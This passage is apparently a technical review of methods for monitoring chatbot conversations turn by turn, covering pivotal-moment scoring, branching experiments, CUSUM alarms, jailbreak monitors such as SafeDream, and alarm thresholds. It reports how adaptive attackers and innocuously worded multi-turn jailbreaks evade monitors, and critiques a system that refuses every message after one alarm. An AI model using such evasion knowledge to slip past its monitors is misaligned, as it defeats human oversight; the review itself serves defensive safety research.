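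Attackers who could adapt to the monitor were much harder to stop. The automated attacker succeeded against TurnGate 26% of the time with one round of five attempts, and almost 68% of the time with five rounds. It succeeded about 77% of the time against the best-performing alternative that Shen and colleagues name. TurnGate also did worse outside its training subject. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity.

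### Moments when the next reply matters most

A closure turn depends on the reply the chatbot has written. *Hanging in the Balance* (Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) instead looks for pivotal moments before anyone has replied, defined as those where the expected outcome of the conversation depends strongly on what comes next. The idea comes from economists' work on suspense. A chess position is suspenseful if the next move could greatly change who is likely to win. Surprise, by contrast, measures how much expectations changed after the move.

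They studied Crisis Text Line, a free American service on which people in a mental-health crisis exchange text messages with counsellors. The outcome of interest was whether the person in crisis abandoned the session. At each message from that person, the method works as follows:

1. A language model, which Nguyen and colleagues had adapted using 10,000 past conversations, writes ten replies that a counsellor might plausibly send.
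2. A second model reads the conversation with each reply added, and estimates the probability that the person will abandon the session.
3. The variance of the ten probabilities is the pivotal score.

In symbols,

PIVₖ = Var[P(outcome | u₁, …, uₖ, u′)],

where u₁ to uₖ are the messages so far and the variance is over the simulated replies u′.

For example, the forecasts for four simulated replies might be 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. Their variance is 0.065, so the choice of reply seems to matter a great deal. At another moment the forecasts might be 0.58, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.61. The expected risk is higher, but the variance is only about 0.0002, so a moment can be very bad without being pivotal. In the crisis sessions, the paraphrased message "I'm not sure what to do anymore" had a high pivotal score, while "I already tried everything, okay?" had a low one.

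A simpler method measures how much the possible replies differ in meaning. Nguyen and colleagues tried this as a baseline and illustrated its weakness with the question "What is your name?", which has many possible answers that hardly affect the outcome.

A risk series doesn't contain the information needed to find pivotal moments. B might have one at turn 6, between the user's question and the chatbot's reply, if some replies would help him and others would deter him. If he would rephrase the question after a refusal, the moment isn't pivotal. C's spike probably isn't pivotal, since the novelist means no harm however the chatbot replies.

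### Testing pivotal moments on real sessions

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 sessions. In half, the person in crisis had abandoned the conversation, and in the other half they had said in a survey that the counsellor was helpful. The two halves matched in length, and the researchers removed the last three turns of each session so that a goodbye wouldn't reveal the outcome. The forecasting model was right 73% of the time.

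Counsellors took an average of 102.0 seconds to reply at the most pivotal tenth of moments and 94.5 seconds at the least pivotal tenth. Their replies weren't significantly longer, so typing time probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap is useful evidence for the method, which never used response times. The baseline that measured differences in meaning showed no significant gap. Still, an upsetting or complicated message could take longer to answer without making the outcome more uncertain.

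In a second test, the researchers compared the forecast before the counsellor's actual reply with the forecast after the person's next message. The forecast changed much more after highly pivotal moments, and was about equally likely to improve or worsen. This test is less independent than the first, because the same forecasting model produced both the pivotal scores and the changes. If the model is very sensitive to small differences in wording at some point in a conversation, both measures will be high there.

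The test against human judgement was very small. One of the researchers, who had permission to read the transcripts, chose the more pivotal moment in each of 20 pairs and agreed with the method 16 times. Random guessing would produce at least 16 matches less than 1% of the time. But each pair consisted of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring moments from the same conversation, so the result doesn't show whether people would agree with the method on less extreme cases.

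Nguyen and colleagues also found that forecasts tended to improve after pivotal moments in successful sessions and worsen after them in unsuccessful ones. It is tempting to conclude that counsellors' replies at these moments decided the outcome. But an accurate forecast would show this pattern even if the replies had no effect. For a well-calibrated forecast p that changes by Δ,

E[Δ | the outcome occurs] = Var(Δ) / p.

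Suppose the probability of abandonment is 0.5 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.2. Among sessions that people later abandon, it rises by 0.08 on average. If the change is only 0.02, the average rise is 0.0008. Larger changes move the probability further towards the true outcome on average because they carry more information about it. Nguyen and colleagues rightly say that their results don't establish a causal link.

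The same problem affects the simulated replies. If a counsellor asks whether the person is still there, the forecast of abandonment will probably rise because counsellors ask this when someone has gone quiet, not because the question drives the person away. High variance can therefore mean that different replies would cause different outcomes, or only that counsellors tend to give those replies in different situations.

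For an AI chatbot, the chatbot itself could generate the alternative replies, which removes one source of error. This would take substantial extra computation, since ten replies at each of ten turns means 100 extra replies and 100 forecasts. But it would allow the system to hand the conversation to a stronger model or a human before replying, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest.

### Replacing a turn and rerunning the conversation

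Under the causal definition, which is closest to the ordinary meaning of the term, a turn is a turning point if replacing it changes what follows. To test this, a researcher copies the conversation before that turn, continues one copy with the original turn and another with a replacement, and compares the later scores. Since any single continuation is partly random, the test requires many pairs of continuations.

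The result can differ sharply from what the scores suggest. In B, replacing turn 6 might barely change the later scores, even though the jump there looks like an obvious turning point. Suppose the researcher replaces that turn with another harmless one about the dating profile, and the user asks his risky question at turn 7 instead. If the rest of the series moves one turn later, the mean score over turns 7 to 10 falls only from 0.48 to 0.47. The user had already decided what he wanted, so the jump revealed his plan but didn't change the direction of the conversation.

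Persistence alone isn't evidence of a turning point either. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, continued conversations with a simulated user after the chatbot's first reply had violated a requirement. The violation rate was 69.1% at the second turn, 67.4% at the third and 67.5% at the fourth. The first violation may have encouraged the later ones, or the user's original request may have led the chatbot to fail repeatedly. Separating these explanations would require replacing the first reply.

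SIM-VAIL, the mental-health audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, includes two experiments of this kind. In each of 482 conversations, both start from the first reply that scored 7 or more.

In the first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the user message just before that reply so that it put less pressure on the chatbot but kept the user's situation and tone. The chatbot then answered both the original and the rewritten message again. Its answer to the rewritten message was much less concerning. This shows that chatbots respond to what a user has just written, but the experiment ended there, so it can't show that the message was a turning point for later turns.

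The second experiment comes closer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the chatbot's concerning reply to be safer, and the simulated user and the chatbot continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite than after the original. Over five further turns, its scores were about 0.41 points lower on the 1-to-10 scale.

The immediate effect is much larger for the user message than for the chatbot's reply. Dividing each test statistic by √482 gives average effects of about 1.7 and 0.4 standard deviations of the paired differences, respectively. The lasting effect of the second rewrite is also small compared with the original reply's score of 7 or more points. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no significant fading over the five turns, but their estimate of 0.031 points per turn would shrink the difference by about 0.12 between the first turn and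 the fifth, so the data don't establish that the effect lasts.

### What the branching experiments show about cause

Selecting turns for their high scores could have skewed the results. A reply that scored 8 partly by chance will usually score lower if the chatbot writes it again, even if nothing else changes. Both experiments avoid this problem. In the first, the chatbot wrote a new reply in both branches. In the second, one branch kept the original reply, but all the later replies that the judge scored were new in both. Since each pair also shared the same earlier conversation, the average difference is good evidence that the rewrites affected what followed in these simulations.

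The selection of conversations limits how widely the result applies. The 482 conversations make up about 60% of the audit, and something had already gone wrong in all of them. The experiment excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a chatbot because it produced only two eligible conversations. Rewriting a reply may have a smaller or larger effect in conversations that never reached a score of 7.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the rewrites, which raises a different problem. It had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour among the nine chatbots. Inserting its words into a conversation with Grok or Gemini removes a bad reply, but it also adds an example of how a safer chatbot talks, which the other chatbot may imitate. A rewrite that kept the concerning content but changed the style would help separate these effects.

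Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user and scored the five later turns. It judged each exchange with the user's message in view, so a calmer user could lower the score even if the reply was no better. It would be a useful check to have people rate a sample of paired replies without seeing the branch labels.

The largest gap is that the methods describe no comparison branches from turns with unremarkable scores. Rewriting the chatbot's second reply might also lower later scores by 0.41 points, even if that reply had scored only 3. In that case, a safer message would help at almost any point, and the first score of 7 would have no special importance. The experiments support the claim that changing one reply can reduce later risk, but they don't show that the chosen reply was a turning point.

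*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses a design that could fill this gap. The study started with 237 conversations in which a model did worse on a task when instructions arrived in pieces. It replaced each chatbot reply except the last, one at a time, with the same neutral placeholder, which removes the original reply without adding another model answer. This produced 1,440 usable branches, about six per conversation, so a researcher can compare the effects of different turns. The study measured task performance, not safety, but the method could transfer to safety scores.

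That study replays the original user messages in every branch, whereas SIM-VAIL generates new ones. Replaying them isolates the effect on the chatbot, but the user may then reply to something the chatbot didn't say in that branch. Generating new messages keeps the conversation coherent but depends on a realistic simulated user. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that fully simulated participants produced conversations unlike those of real people. It therefore changed a single human message, kept everything before it fixed and looked only at the AI coach's next response, which shifted in the predicted direction. This test is more controlled than a five-turn simulation but can't show a lasting effect.

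### When a conversation recovers

In conversation D, different definitions lead to different interventions. The first high score comes at turn 5 and the peak at turn 6. If the man asks at turn 7 what he should do, that question may be the pivotal moment, because the chatbot could encourage him to confront his neighbours or help him check whether he is right. Under the causal definition, the conversation can have two turning points. Replacing the chatbot's first agreement with him, perhaps at turn 2, might have prevented the rise, and replacing its more careful reply at turn 7 might have prevented the recovery.

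A fall in the scores also doesn't show that the chatbot has returned to its earlier state. In one experiment, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* extended a conversation about chakras with a final exchange in which the user told the model it had been under evaluation and asked it to review its answers. The model criticised what it had written, and its internal representation of the facts moved substantially, but not fully, back towards the correct answers. If risk behaves similarly, a chatbot that has just corrected itself may still be easier to lead into unsafe replies than one at the start of a conversation. A monitor that discards the earlier turns once the scores fall would miss this.

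## Raising an alarm while the conversation is running

The search for step changes in a finished conversation uses the turns on both sides of a jump. A monitor that runs during the conversation has only the turns so far, and after each one it must either raise an alarm or wait. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the alarm as a stopping time:

τ = min{t : W(x₁, …, xₜ) > b}.

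Here W is a statistic computed from the scores up to turn t, and b is the alarm level. The decision at turn t can't depend on later turns, so some alarms will look mistaken after a few more turns.

### What the missing turns cost

At turn 6 of conversation B and turn 5 of conversation C, each series consists of several low scores followed by one high one, and C, the harmless conversation, looks worse. Only the next few turns show that B's scores stay high and C's don't. A monitor that relies on the scores can avoid the false alarm in C only by waiting, which gives a harmful conversation time to continue.

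After every turn, a monitor could rerun the permutation test for a step. In B, the p-value would be 2/6 ≈ 0.33 at turn 6, 2/21 ≈ 0.10 at turn 7 and 2/56 ≈ 0.04 at turn 8, so a monitor using the 5% level would raise its alarm at turn 8. But every rerun could produce a false alarm, so over a long safe conversation the probability of at least one would rise well above 5%. Online methods instead update a running statistic and use one alarm level that allows for the repeated checks.

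### The cumulative-sum rule

The best-known online method is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates after each turn:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches the alarm level h. Scores above the reference value k increase the sum and scores below k reduce it. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long calm opening doesn't build up credit that would hide later trouble. (The CUSUM statistic used to find the best split in a finished series is related, but it requires the whole series.)

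The rule comes from comparing two explanations of the scores. Suppose they are independent, with probability density f₀ before the change and f₁ from the change onwards. The evidence in a single score is its log-likelihood ratio,

ℓₜ = log[f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)],

which is positive when the score is more likely after the change than before it. If the change came at turn j, the total evidence for it by turn t is ℓⱼ + … + ℓₜ. Earlier turns cancel out, because both explanations assign them the density f₀.

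Since nobody knows j, the rule uses the largest of these sums, or zero if none is positive. It doesn't have to recompute them all. The best sum ending at turn t either extends the best sum ending at turn t − 1 or starts afresh, so

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ).

If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and their mean changes from μ₀ to μ₁, the ratio is

ℓₜ = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²] · [xₜ − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2].

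The first factor only changes the units, so the developer can drop it and adjust h to match. This leaves the first version of the rule, with k halfway between the safe and risky means. For a safe mean of 0.12, a k of 0.25 is therefore best suited to detecting a rise to 0.38.

The dropped factor still determines how much evidence an alarm level represents. With these two means and σ = 0.2, a sum of 0.5 indicates that the scores since the most likely change point are about 26 times as probable at the risky level as at the safe one. With σ = 0.1, the same sum indicates that they are more than 400,000 times as probable. An alarm level copied from another monitor may therefore be far too strict or too lenient.

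### CUSUM on the three conversations

With k = 0.25 and h = 0.5, the sums are as follows. They are zero in all three conversations before turn 5.

| Turn | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (drift) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| B (step) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| C (one spike) | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 9 in A and turn 8 in B, and never in C. The fixed threshold of 0.45 raises alarms at turn 9 in A, turn 6 in B and turn 5 in C. Compared with the fixed threshold, CUSUM raises the alarm at the same turn in A and two turns later in B, and avoids the false alarm in C.

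Whether raising the alarm two turns earlier is worth a false alarm depends on what can happen in those turns. The delay makes the alarm too late if the reply at turn 6 could complete a dangerous plan, but it hardly matters if the harm comes from months of small reassurances. A monitor can also use both rules, with CUSUM for persistent risk and a high fixed threshold, such as 0.7, for a single acute turn. This combination gives the same alarms as CUSUM alone in all three conversations.

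An alarm level of 0.4 would flag B at turn 7 without flagging C. However, C's sum reaches 0.37, so a slightly worse score for the novelist's question would set off the alarm.

The running average with a session threshold of 0.25 raised its alarm at turn 8 in both A and B, one turn before CUSUM did in A. But it gets slower as the calm part of the conversation gets longer. If B had begun with 20 calm turns instead of five, the average would have needed 12 risky turns to reach 0.25, while CUSUM would still have needed three.

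CUSUM also estimates when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which applies the rule to the words within a single prompt, takes the last reset to zero as the change point. In B the last zero is at turn 5, which correctly places the start of the risky stretch at turn 6. In A the estimate is turn 5, but that is only where the climbing scores first exceeded 0.25.

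### What the optimality result promises

In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay in detecting a change among all rules that meet the same limit on false alarms. The limit is a minimum average number of turns before a false alarm when every score is safe. The worst case means the worst possible turn for the change and the worst possible scores before it.

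The theorem assumes that the scores are independent, that the change is abrupt and lasting, and that the developer knows both f₀ and f₁. Conversations violate all these assumptions to some extent. Neighbouring turns resemble each other, a drift like A's has no single change point, and harmful conversations don't share one distribution of scores. Xie suggests that a more relevant model for chatbots may be one in which the way each score depends on earlier scores changes, and possibly keeps changing.

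The theorem also does not limit the share of safe conversations that set off an alarm. Suppose false alarms occur at a steady rate of one per 1,000 turns. About 1% of safe ten-turn conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 95% of safe 3,000-turn conversations. A monitor that seems reliable to people who ask quick questions could therefore be intolerable to people who talk to a chatbot every day.

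*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) states a more basic condition. The amount added at each turn must be negative on average in safe conversations and positive on average once the harmful pattern has begun. A true log-likelihood ratio always meets this condition. A risk score minus a reference value may not, but a developer can check whether it does on labelled conversations.

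### Bayesian online detection

CUSUM keeps one number and requires the developer to assume a risky level. Bayesian online change-point detection instead keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change. At every turn, either the current stretch continues or a new one begins, so each possibility splits in two. The monitor weights each possibility by how well it predicts the new score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

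For example, a developer who expects a change once every 20 turns would give each turn a 5% probability of a change before seeing its score. If the new score is ten times as likely in a new stretch as in the old one, the probability rises to about 34%. Another high score would then raise the probability that the change came one turn ago.

This method works without knowing the new level in advance, and it gives a reviewer a probability for each possible onset turn. However, the developer has to specify how often changes occur and how much scores vary between them, and a ten-turn conversation gives little information about either. The method also reacts to both falls and rises, and it could treat C's spike as two changes in quick succession. A monitor would therefore need to check that the current level is high before raising an alarm.

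### SafeDream

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, use CUSUM to detect jailbreaks before the chatbot gives in. Before each reply, their system takes the activations that the conversation so far produces in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It compresses these 3,584 numbers to 69, and a small network turns them into a risk score rₜ. CUSUM then adds up the log-odds of the scores:

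Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + log[rₜ/(1 − rₜ)] − κ),

where κ is the reference value. If Gₜ reaches the alarm level, the system raises an alarm.

If Gₜ is in a grey zone just below that level, a second network simulates 16 possible futures of three turns each. This network is trained to predict how the 69 numbers change after a user's message. Eight of the futures use messages drawn at random from known attacks, and eight use messages from harmless conversations. If the attack futures end with a much higher average G than the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early. In a test that used only attack futures, the false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6%.

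Yan and colleagues measure the lead, the number of turns by which the alarm precedes the first harmful reply. They compared SafeDream with eight other methods on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks and on harmless conversations about the same topics. One of the strongest competitors, TARS, retrains the chatbot itself, and a refusal by the retrained chatbot counts as an alarm.

| Test set | SafeDream: lead | SafeDream: false alarms | TARS: lead | TARS: false alarms |
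|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 7.9% | 0.38 turns | 5.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 6.6% | 0.55 turns | 5.7% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 8.0% | 0.31 turns | 4.2% |

SafeDream had the longest lead on every test set, but TARS had fewer false alarms on all three. Another retraining method, X-Boundary, also had fewer false alarms than SafeDream on XGuard-Train (7.0%). Readers need to consider lead and false alarms together, because a monitor that always raised an alarm at turn 1 would have the longest possible lead.

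The lead also depends on what counts as a harmful reply. In the main results, two of three classifiers must flag it. If one flag is enough, SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train falls to −1.53, meaning the alarm comes about a turn and a half after the harmful reply on average. SafeDream still beats the other methods in that comparison. An alarm on the same turn as the harmful reply (a lead of zero) can still block it, because SafeDream decides before the chatbot replies.

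Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. Without CUSUM, the lead on XGuard-Train grew to 1.49 turns but the false-alarm rate rose to 13.8%, an expected trade-off because CUSUM accumulates evidence before raising an alarm. Without the simulated futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns and the false-alarm rate rose to 10.2%. This second rise in false alarms is puzzling because, under the stated rule, the simulations can only add alarms. It probably comes from another difference between the versions, such as the extra training on simulated futures or a different alarm level.

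Log-odds also give extreme scores great weight. SafeDream limits its scores to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so the log-odds can reach 13.8. If κ were −3, one score at the upper limit would add 16.8 to the sum, more than the total from five turns scored at 0.5. A single overconfident score could then set off the alarm, although CUSUM is supposed to require persistent risk.

### A reference value that is too low

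SafeDream sets κ to the average log-odds in harmless conversations, so the amounts added at each turn of a harmless conversation average zero, and the sum behaves like a random walk that can't go below zero. After t turns it is typically about 0.8σ√t, where σ is the standard deviation of a single turn's log-odds. That is 2.5σ after ten turns but 8σ after a hundred. Yan and colleagues write that this choice of κ keeps the sum near zero when nothing is wrong, but that isn't true of a long conversation, and any fixed alarm level will eventually produce a false alarm.

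The derivation of CUSUM avoids this problem by placing the reference value halfway between the safe and risky averages, so that the sum tends to fall during safe turns. Suppose the values are independent and normally distributed, and the alarm level is five standard deviations. With the reference value at the safe average, the first false alarm comes after about 38 turns on average. Raising the reference value by half a standard deviation extends this to about 930 turns but also delays detection. If the average rises by one standard deviation, the alarm takes about ten turns instead of six.

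The paper doesn't address this problem, since it gives no values for κ or the alarm level and includes no test on long safe conversations. Conversations average about five turns in XGuard-Train and 8.7 in SafeMTData, and the harmless ones have similar lengths. The sum can't wander much in so few turns, so an alarm level suited to that length will work. The false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0% may therefore be accurate for short conversations but far below the true rate for conversations that last all evening.

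A low reference value can even help when the text is short. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* standardises its scores, sets the reference value to 0 in its main tests and also tries −0.5 and 0.5. The value −0.5 improved the balance of correct detections and false alarms on all six language models, although it lies outside the range for which the classical theory holds. A prompt ends before the steady rise causes many false alarms, but a conversation may last long enough for this to become a problem.

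### Why an average can't register persistence

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is how to combine message scores when only a few messages score above zero. Some companies place a proxy, a program that checks each request, between their software and the language model. To keep checks fast and cheap, the proxy compares messages with lists of suspicious phrases instead of running a language model. Most messages match nothing and score zero.

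A weighted average has an obvious limitation. If every turn scores s, then

Σwᵢs / Σwᵢ = s

for any weights wᵢ and any number of turns. Twenty suspicious turns in a row get the same score as one suspicious turn on its own. An average also can't exceed the highest single score, so if no turn reaches 0.7, the average can't reach it either. Corll goes too far in claiming that a persistently suspicious conversation scores the same as an otherwise clean one with a single suspicious turn. Clean turns pull the average down, as they do in C. What an average can't show is how long the risk has lasted.

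Corll's alternative starts from the highest score and adds to it:

score = min(1, peak + 0.45m + 0.15(c − 1) + bonuses).

Here m is the share of turns that match at least one phrase, and c is the number of phrase categories the conversation matches. The category term is zero if nothing matches. Rising scores add 0.2, and sending nearly the same message repeatedly adds 0.7. The proxy blocks the request when the conversation's score reaches 0.7. If four turns each score 0.5 in the same single category, the conversation scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, compared with an average of 0.5. If only the last of four turns scores above zero, at 0.3, the conversation scores about 0.41.

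However, m is an average, so four suspicious turns out of four get the same score as 20 out of 20. CUSUM with a reference value of 0.25 distinguishes them, with sums of 1 and 5. The formula also works only if most turns score exactly zero. In A, B and C every turn scores above zero, so m is 1 throughout and even the novelist gets the maximum score. Counting only turns above 0.4 would help, but the peak and m together would still give C 0.71 at turn 5, enough for a false alarm. By turn 10 the total would have fallen to 0.665, because m falls from one turn in five to one in ten, so a test on finished conversations would miss the false alarm.

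The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. Corll built nearly all of the attacks from suspicious sentences in the categories that the phrase lists cover, so the 90.8% reflects how well the formula combines matches more than how well it detects real misuse. The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attacks use innocuous language.

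Corll says the results come from conversations held out for the final test, but the experiment used to choose the weight of 0.45 lists the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations. The final test may therefore have reused the data that determined the settings. The formula is also sensitive to small changes in the weight. In the same experiment, raising it from 0.375 to 0.4 increased the share of attacks caught from 77.4% to 89.8%. Two categories of phrase score 0.3, and with a weight of 0.4, a conversation that matches one of them at every turn just reaches 0.7.

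### After the first alarm

A monitor also needs a rule for what happens after an alarm. A developer can reset CUSUM to zero, so that the monitor looks for a new accumulation of risk. The system in *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead refuses every message after its first refusal. It rates each message from 1 to 5 and adds a term for signs of danger in the earlier conversation or the chatbot's last reply. This term counts fully when the current message is rated 1 and not at all when it is rated 5. A further penalty applies when the total has not fallen over three turns. As written, this condition includes totals that stay completely flat.

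Ma and colleagues reason that later messages are probably part of the same attack. This makes sense when the main concern is deliberate misuse. But one false alarm would permanently end the novelist's conversation, and shutting out a person in a mental-health crisis could itself cause harm.

In tests with two small open models, THRD reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 4% or less and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 2.8 percentage points. But the harmless requests were single prompts, so the test doesn't measure the effect of refusing the rest of a conversation, and we can't tell from these results whether that effect is acceptable.

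### The chance of failure in the next two turns

Survival analysis puts the question differently. Instead of asking whether the scores have changed, it estimates how likely the conversation is to fail soon. The method originated in medicine and engineering, where researchers study how long patients or machines last. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability of failure at turn t for a conversation that has not failed before then:

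h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t),

where T is the turn of the first failure. The probability of getting past turn t without a failure is the survival function,

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] · [1 − h(2)] · … · [1 − h(t)].

The constant 10% chance of a boundary breach per turn, used earlier as a comparison for the study by Cheng and colleagues, is a hazard in this sense.

Survival analysis can also use conversations that end without a failure. If a conversation ends after eight safe turns, the analyst treats it as censored, meaning that the failure, if any, would have come later. This avoids inventing scores for the missing turns. The results can still be biased if conversations end for reasons related to their risk, because the method usually assumes they don't.

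Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) built a monitor on these ideas in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. In their study, a chatbot first answers a question correctly, then receives up to eight follow-up messages that challenge or mislead it. The event is a factual failure, defined as the chatbot's first inconsistent answer. Their data cover nine language models and 36,951 turns. The monitor's inputs include how much the user's messages change in meaning, how long the messages are, the subject, and which model is answering.

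After each turn, the monitor estimates the probability of a failure within the next two:

risk = 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t).

If those turns have hazards of 0.1 and 0.2, the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The monitor warns when the risk exceeds a threshold chosen on the training data. Li and colleagues compared it with a simpler monitor that warns when the change in meaning exceeds a threshold.

| Monitor | Warned before failure (88 conversations) | Warned with no failure (52 conversations) |
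|---|---|---|
| Survival model | 76% | 19% |
| Drift threshold | 62% | 32% |

The survival model did better on both counts, but the sample was small, and the difference was only about 12 more useful warnings and seven fewer false ones. Its timely warnings came a median of two turns before the failure. Li and colleagues computed the warnings after the fact, so their results don't show whether acting on one would have prevented a failure. A conversation counted as safe might also have failed at turn 9.

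A more serious concern is that the monitor may have used later turns. The survival model uses summaries of the drift in each conversation, and it's unclear from the main text whether these summaries stop at the turn where the monitor makes its estimate. If they cover the whole conversation, the results don't apply to live monitoring.

The same question affects one of the paper's main findings, that a large total drift protects against failure. Longer conversations have more turns in which to accumulate drift, so a large total may result from surviving rather than cause it. The paper also reports evidence against this finding, since the quarter of conversations with the most total drift failed at a median of 4.2 turns, earlier than the low-risk group.

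For safety, the event could instead be the first harmful reply. Estimating the hazard would then require enough recorded harmful replies, which are harder to collect than wrong answers to exam questions.

### Accumulation needs a signal

All these methods rely on adding up weak evidence across turns. Suppose risky turns score higher than safe ones by an average of d, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Over n turns, the difference between the totals grows to nd while the noise grows only to σ√n, so more turns help unless d is zero. A difference of half a standard deviation is hard to detect in one turn, but after 16 turns the totals differ by two of their own standard deviations.

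Pratap and colleagues found that a CUSUM monitor raised an alarm in about 12% of conversations with successful misuse and about 15% of clean ones. The clean conversations were those in which the misuse did not succeed, rather than ordinary use, so some of those alarms may have been justified. Even so, the monitor was no better than chance at identifying the conversations that ended in harm. Pratap and colleagues attribute this to scores that did not rise in harmful conversations. If so, changing the alarm level would not fix the monitor, and the optimality theorem doesn't apply.

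A similar problem occurs in reasoning tasks, where a model that has settled on a wrong figure can continue to reason coherently from it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested language models on 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or an inventory. As the conversation history grew, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. Measures of consistency and logical coherence fell far less, and repeated answers became more similar.

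Şenol applied CUSUM and four other detectors to these measures, with alarm levels set on dialogues in which nothing changed. None gave a reliable early warning across the models, and a single 100-turn dialogue was too short to detect any but very large drops. The main setting may have contributed, because it averaged the last 20 readings and so produced no value before turn 20, by which time accuracy in the full-history dialogues had already collapsed.

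Context-conditioned scores may contain a signal that local scores lack, but they can make CUSUM count the same evidence more than once. If the input is the highest score so far, the novelist's question adds 0.37 at turn 5 and again at turn 6, so the sum reaches 0.74 and the monitor raises a false alarm. This is another reason to show the scorer the whole conversation but have it score only the last message.

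## Setting the alarm threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, whether it checks single scores or adds them up as CUSUM does. The developer usually decides how many false alarms are tolerable, then uses labelled conversations to find a threshold that stays within that limit. This is difficult because every turn is another chance for a false alarm and because harmful conversations are rare.

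### A small chance at every turn

If a threshold flags 1% of safe turns and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% in a 20-turn conversation and 63% in a 100-turn one. Neighbouring turns tend to have similar scores, so false alarms bunch together and the true figures are usually lower, but a developer can't calculate how much lower from the per-turn rate alone.

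One safe way to limit false alarms is to divide the rate permitted per conversation by the number of turns, so a 5% limit over 20 turns allows 0.25% per turn. This works even if the turns are dependent, but it is stricter than necessary and requires a maximum conversation length. It is better to set the threshold using whole conversations. The developer only needs the highest value of the monitor's statistic from each safe conversation, because the monitor raises an alarm during a conversation if that value reaches the threshold.

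The CUSUM value peaks at 0.83 in conversation A, 1.13 in B and only 0.37 in C, the novelist's conversation. A CUSUM threshold between 0.37 and 0.83 can therefore catch A and B without a false alarm on C, which no threshold on the raw scores can do.

Accuracy on complete prompts is a poor guide to this per-conversation rate. In Qiu and Li's replay experiment, the detector that was more accurate of the two on complete prompts flagged every harmless conversation. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold using whole conversations that the monitor has checked turn by turn.

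### When harm is rare

If a share π of conversations is harmful, and the monitor has power p and false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are correct is

πp / [πp + (1 − π)f].

With one harmful conversation in 1,000, two monitors would give these results per 100,000 conversations:

| | Power 80%, false-alarm rate 5% | Power 50%, false-alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 80 | 50 |
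| Harmful conversations missed | 20 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 1.6% | 33% |

Even if the monitor with the 5% false-alarm rate caught every harmful conversation, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. An alarm multiplies the odds of harm by p/f, the ratio of power to the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be correct, power has to be 999 times the false-alarm rate.

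The choice between the two monitors depends on what an alarm does. The looser one catches 30 more harmful conversations but raises about 163 extra false alarms for each. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a helpline banner, but not if it closes an account. The choice also depends on how common harmful conversations are among the service's users. If one conversation in 50 were harmful, a quarter of the looser monitor's alarms would be correct.

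### Conformal risk control

When a risk score is accurate, an alarm threshold limits the share of *alarms* that are wrong, but not the share of *safe conversations* that set one off. If a score of 0.99 means a 99% chance of harm, at most 1% of alarms at that threshold should be wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which such an alarm still flags many of the safe cases. In terms of risk scores, suppose 99,000 cases score 0.995 and 1,000 score 0.5, and both scores are accurate. Then 495 of the first group and 500 of the second are safe, so an alarm at 0.99 flags 495 of the 995 safe cases, or about half. Most cases in this example are harmful. Where harm is rare, the same threshold would cause very few false alarms but could miss nearly all the harm.

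Conformal risk control avoids the problem by counting false alarms directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for many kinds of error. For false alarms, the developer collects n safe conversations as a calibration set, kept apart from the data used to build the scorer. Let R̂(c) be the share of them that a threshold c would flag at any turn. The method picks the lowest c for which

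[n/(n + 1)] · R̂(c) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target false-alarm rate. If c flags k of the n conversations, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

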